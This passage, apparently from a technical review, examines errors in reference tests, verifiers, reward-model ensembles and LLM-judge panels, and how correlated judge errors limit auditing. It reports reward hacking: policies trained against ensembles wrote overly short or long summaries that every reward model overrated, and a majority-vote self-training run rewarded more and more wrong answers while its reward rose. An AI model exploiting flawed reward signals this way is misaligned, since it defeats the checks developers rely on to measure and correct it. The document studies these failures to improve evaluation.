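Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, accepting wrong solutions, because a test suite covers only the inputs its author thought of. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, which lowered measured success rates by up to 19% to 29%. The study also found errors in 11% of the reference solutions. Another study sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. For 28.5% of these tasks, an automated search found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

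Stricter tests are not always a better reference. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that an extended suite rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of those samples were wrong. Treating the extended suite as ground truth would therefore have about doubled the count of false positives. When language models wrote replacement tests for software tasks, 62% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

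Database queries may have the worst reference answers. Zhu and Kang found that 372 of 600 training examples (62%) from BIRD, in which a model turns a question into a query, needed correction. One author proposed each correction and another checked it. Across five models, training on the uncorrected examples gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

The most quoted estimate of errors in step labels is that approximately 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. This may well be right, but the only source *DeepSeekMath* gives for it is a comment on the dataset's GitHub page, and Gupta and Joshi, who repeat the figure, cite *DeepSeekMath*.

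Developers usually assess step labels by comparing labellers. Uesato and colleagues had a second person label 20% of their solutions. They then dropped annotators who often disagreed with others and problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous, which removed about 20% of their data. For *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model labelled the steps of systems that search for information before answering, and members of the research team agreed with 84% of its labels on 50 solutions. At least one side was wrong about the other 16%, but the comparison does not show which. It also would not have revealed a flaw in the criteria, as with a shared rubric.

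### Correcting for a known error rate

Suppose a verifier accepts 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right. A developer audits them with a reference checker that rejects every wrong answer but also 10% of right ones. The checker rejects 145 answers, 50 wrong and 95 right, so the verifier's error rate on accepted answers appears to be 14.5%, nearly three times the true figure of 5%. About two thirds of the verifier's apparent errors are actually the checker's mistakes.

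If the developer knows the reference's error rates, a short calculation corrects the total. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, $A$ the share that the reference accepts, and $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ the reference's false positive and false negative rates. Then

$$A = p(1-\rho^-) + (1-p)\rho^+, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{A - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}.$$

In the example, $A$ is 0.855, so $p$ = 0.855 / 0.9 = 0.95, which is correct. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

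The result is very sensitive to the error rate that the developer assumes.

| Assumed false negative rate of the reference | Estimated share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14.5% |
| 5% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 5.0% |
| 12% | 2.8% |
| 15% | Below zero |

If the developer measured the 10% on 200 answers known to be right, the estimate of 5% wrong answers has a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the developer could hardly use the audit to tell a very good verifier from one with twice the estimated error rate.

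The formula also assumes that the reference's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, but verifiers and references often misjudge the same answers. If the verifier has already rejected most oddly formatted answers, few of them are among the 1,000 it accepted, and the reference wrongly rejects fewer than 10%. The correction then makes the verifier look better than it is. The error rates should therefore come from a hand check of answers the verifier accepted.

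*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a human check of verifiers that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote as programs. The experimenters gave up on reviewing the code because it takes shortcuts that are incomplete in theory but work on the answers that occur in practice. Instead, one author judged 177 model outputs and confirmed 99 of the verifiers' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections.

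Checks of this kind provide weaker evidence when the cases share a source of error. *VeRA* (2026) used programs to generate new versions of competition problems and their answers, and experts found no errors in the 209 variants they checked. If the variants were independent, the error rate would be below 1.4% with 95% confidence. But variants of the same problem share an answer program, so one bug could make all their answers wrong. Counting each of the 149 families of variants once raises the bound to 2.0%. Reference answers for deliberately harder versions were much less reliable at first, since only 1,733 of 2,299 candidates passed the first audit.

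Developers can apply the same idea to training. Gupta and Joshi describe a correction to the policy's update that needs only the checker's false negative rate. The developer estimates this rate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second verifier. When a checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, the correction raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers' errors, it added 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang's experiment showed that the correction does not help when the errors depend on the question.

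A corrected total still doesn't show which answers are wrong. Reading all 145 disagreements would, and it would take about a seventh of the work of reading all 1,000 answers. In the example, this finds every error because the reference never accepts a wrong answer. If the reference sometimes did, the developer would also have to sample the answers that the verifier and the reference both accept.

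### Reward-model ensembles

Judges do much worse without a reference answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang et al., 2025) tested 12 language models on 2,000 answers, half of them right. Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% of the answers correctly with the reference in its prompt and 78.9% without it. Ten of the other models lost between 6 and 19 percentage points. The remaining model, which has one billion parameters, did worse than guessing in both conditions.

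An old way to make up the loss is to combine several verifiers and trust them less when they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using the set-up of Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model replaces human judges. They trained five small reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed. They scored each answer by the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance between the models. The lowest score is too high only if all five models overrate the answer.

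In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty led to overoptimization, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The plain mean did lead to overoptimization with those noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious scores also needed a small penalty on KL divergence to avoid overoptimization. Both scores are underconfident by design. If five unbiased scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest is on average 1.16 standard deviations too low, which counteracts the optimizer's curse.

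Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human labels. They pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when they used one reward model to pick the highest-scoring of many samples, reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate that sample too, while those with different pretraining gave it a clearly lower score. Ensembles of separately pretrained models therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like those Coste and colleagues had used.

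Even the better ensembles did not stop reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote overly short summaries, while those trained for summary quality wrote overly long ones. All the reward models in an ensemble gave these summaries high scores, so averaging the scores changed little.

As with correlated rollouts, if any two models' errors have correlation $\varphi$, the variance of the mean never falls below $\varphi$ times that of a single score, however many models a developer adds. The cautious scores do not help with shared errors either. If all five models overrate an answer by the same amount, the variance between their scores does not change, and the lowest score is also too high. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for training. As an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy converges to the one that is best according to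 the biased average.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Panels of language-model judges have the same weakness, including the three-judge panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used as ground truth for rubrics. Kohli (2026) measured its effect in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The ground truth for each item was the majority label of 100 people.

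If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\varphi$, the panel provides as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. For nine judges, two effective votes correspond to a correlation of about 0.44. Kohli measured 0.391 on 1,000 items from the dataset MNLI, which gives 2.18 votes, and 0.440 on RewardBench, which gives 1.99. At a correlation of 0.391, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6 votes.

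The table compares the panel's majority vote with its best member and with a simulation in which the same judges make independent errors. SNLI and AlphaNLI are two other datasets about inferences between sentences.

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
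| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because finding the best judge requires ground truth. The gap between the panel and a vote among independent judges is more informative. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Obvious remedies did little. A panel with only the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes, and the most strongly correlated pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. However, Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which a method that accounts for shared errors beat majority voting on most benchmarks.

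Some of the shared errors on MNLI may be due to doubtful labels, since a third of the items came from those that people disagreed on most. But RewardBench has clearer labels and its number of effective votes was no higher, so doubtful labels are unlikely to be the main explanation. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models could be either more alike or less alike.

### What agreement and disagreement reveal

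If two judges give opposite verdicts on 18% of answers, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 9%. This holds without any ground truth, provided each answer has a correct verdict. Disagreement sets no useful upper limit, however. Suppose both judges have error rate $e$ and their errors have correlation $\varphi$. They disagree on a share

$$D = 2e(1-e)(1-\varphi)$$

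of answers. If $D$ is 18%, the error rate is 10% for independent errors but about 20% for a correlation of 0.44. Two judges that always make the same mistakes never disagree at all.

Agreement between models is still some evidence that they are right, but how strong it is depends on the task. When two models agreed that an answer matched the key, Xu and colleagues found them right in 199 of 200 cases. Comparing an answer with a key is easy, so the models have few mistakes to share. On MNLI, where judges have no key to compare with, Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right on more than 99.9%.

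Judges can also agree because they lack the same information. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a GPT model and Claude checked the same 57 chains of reasoning. They both accepted 32, both rejected 14 and disagreed on 11. The text they read omitted parts of the intermediate results, so some of the 14 joint rejections may be due to the omissions rather than bad reasoning. No person or proof checker examined the chains, so we can't tell from these counts whether the judges were right.

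### Auditing where verifiers disagree

Disagreement is more useful for deciding what to audit. The items in Kohli's MNLI test divide as follows.

| Nine judges | Items | Majority verdict wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 319 | 29 | 9% |
| Some disagree | 681 | 251 | 37% |

A disputed item was four times as likely to be an error as a unanimous one. Auditing every disputed item would have caught 90% of the errors but required checking 68% of the items. Auditing only disputed items saves more work when fewer items are disputed.

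Yan and colleagues used disagreement between judges to build a harder benchmark, VerifyBench-Hard. Eighteen models wrote about 1.45 million answers, and five judges compared them with the reference answers. People then labeled a sample of the answers on which the judges split three to two. Of the final 1,000 answers, 709 were wrong and 291 right. GPT-4o, which was not one of the five judges, judged 72.6% of them correctly, compared with 93.2% on the ordinary benchmark. Marking every answer wrong would have scored 70.9%, so another model judge adds little in such cases, and they are worth having a person label.

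Disagreement can also help decide which answers people should label. Liu and colleagues started with 1.3 million answers and dropped those on which three Qwen2.5 models agreed, because they were too easy to be useful. They then had DeepSeek-V3 judge the rest with several prompts, and people labelled many of the answers on which its verdicts still differed. In *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction* (2025), a PRM trained on 40,000 examples chosen for their uncertainty found errors better than PRMs trained on 200,000 to 500,000 automatically labelled examples. It also beat a PRM trained on the same number of examples chosen by similarity, which is better evidence that the choice of examples mattered.

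The drawback is that people never see a mistake that all the judges share. Liu and colleagues' pipeline would have dropped a wrong answer at the first stage if all three Qwen models had accepted it. A set of disputed cases is therefore good for training and comparing verifiers, but it cannot be used to measure how often a verifier errs overall.

To find shared mistakes, a developer can also audit a random sample of unanimous cases. At the 9% error rate on unanimous MNLI items, auditing 32 random items gives a 95% chance of finding at least one shared mistake. At the 0.5% rate that Xu and colleagues found, the same chance requires auditing about 600 items.

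### Training on a majority vote

Some developers train a policy without reference answers by rewarding answers that match the policy's own most common answer. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only 37% of these most common answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most rewards can be correct because wrong answers often differ from each other. Suppose 64 answers to a problem include ten copies of one wrong answer, four right answers and 50 other wrong answers, all different. The ten copies are wrongly rewarded and the four right answers wrongly get no reward, but the 50 other wrong answers correctly get none, so 78% of the rewards are correct.

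That figure is misleading because only wrong answers earn a reward on this problem, and GRPO would make them more common. Still, this kind of training has raised accuracy considerably on small sets of problems, probably because the policy's majority answer was right often enough. Longer training on large sets tends to fail. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

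A small amount of outside checking can help a lot when ground truth is missing. A policy rewarded for the majority answer only after a Lean proof had confirmed it averaged 35.4 over nine benchmarks, close to the 35.6 of a policy trained with the true answers. In another experiment, supplying true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers targeted the labels, but not when they chose the problems at random.
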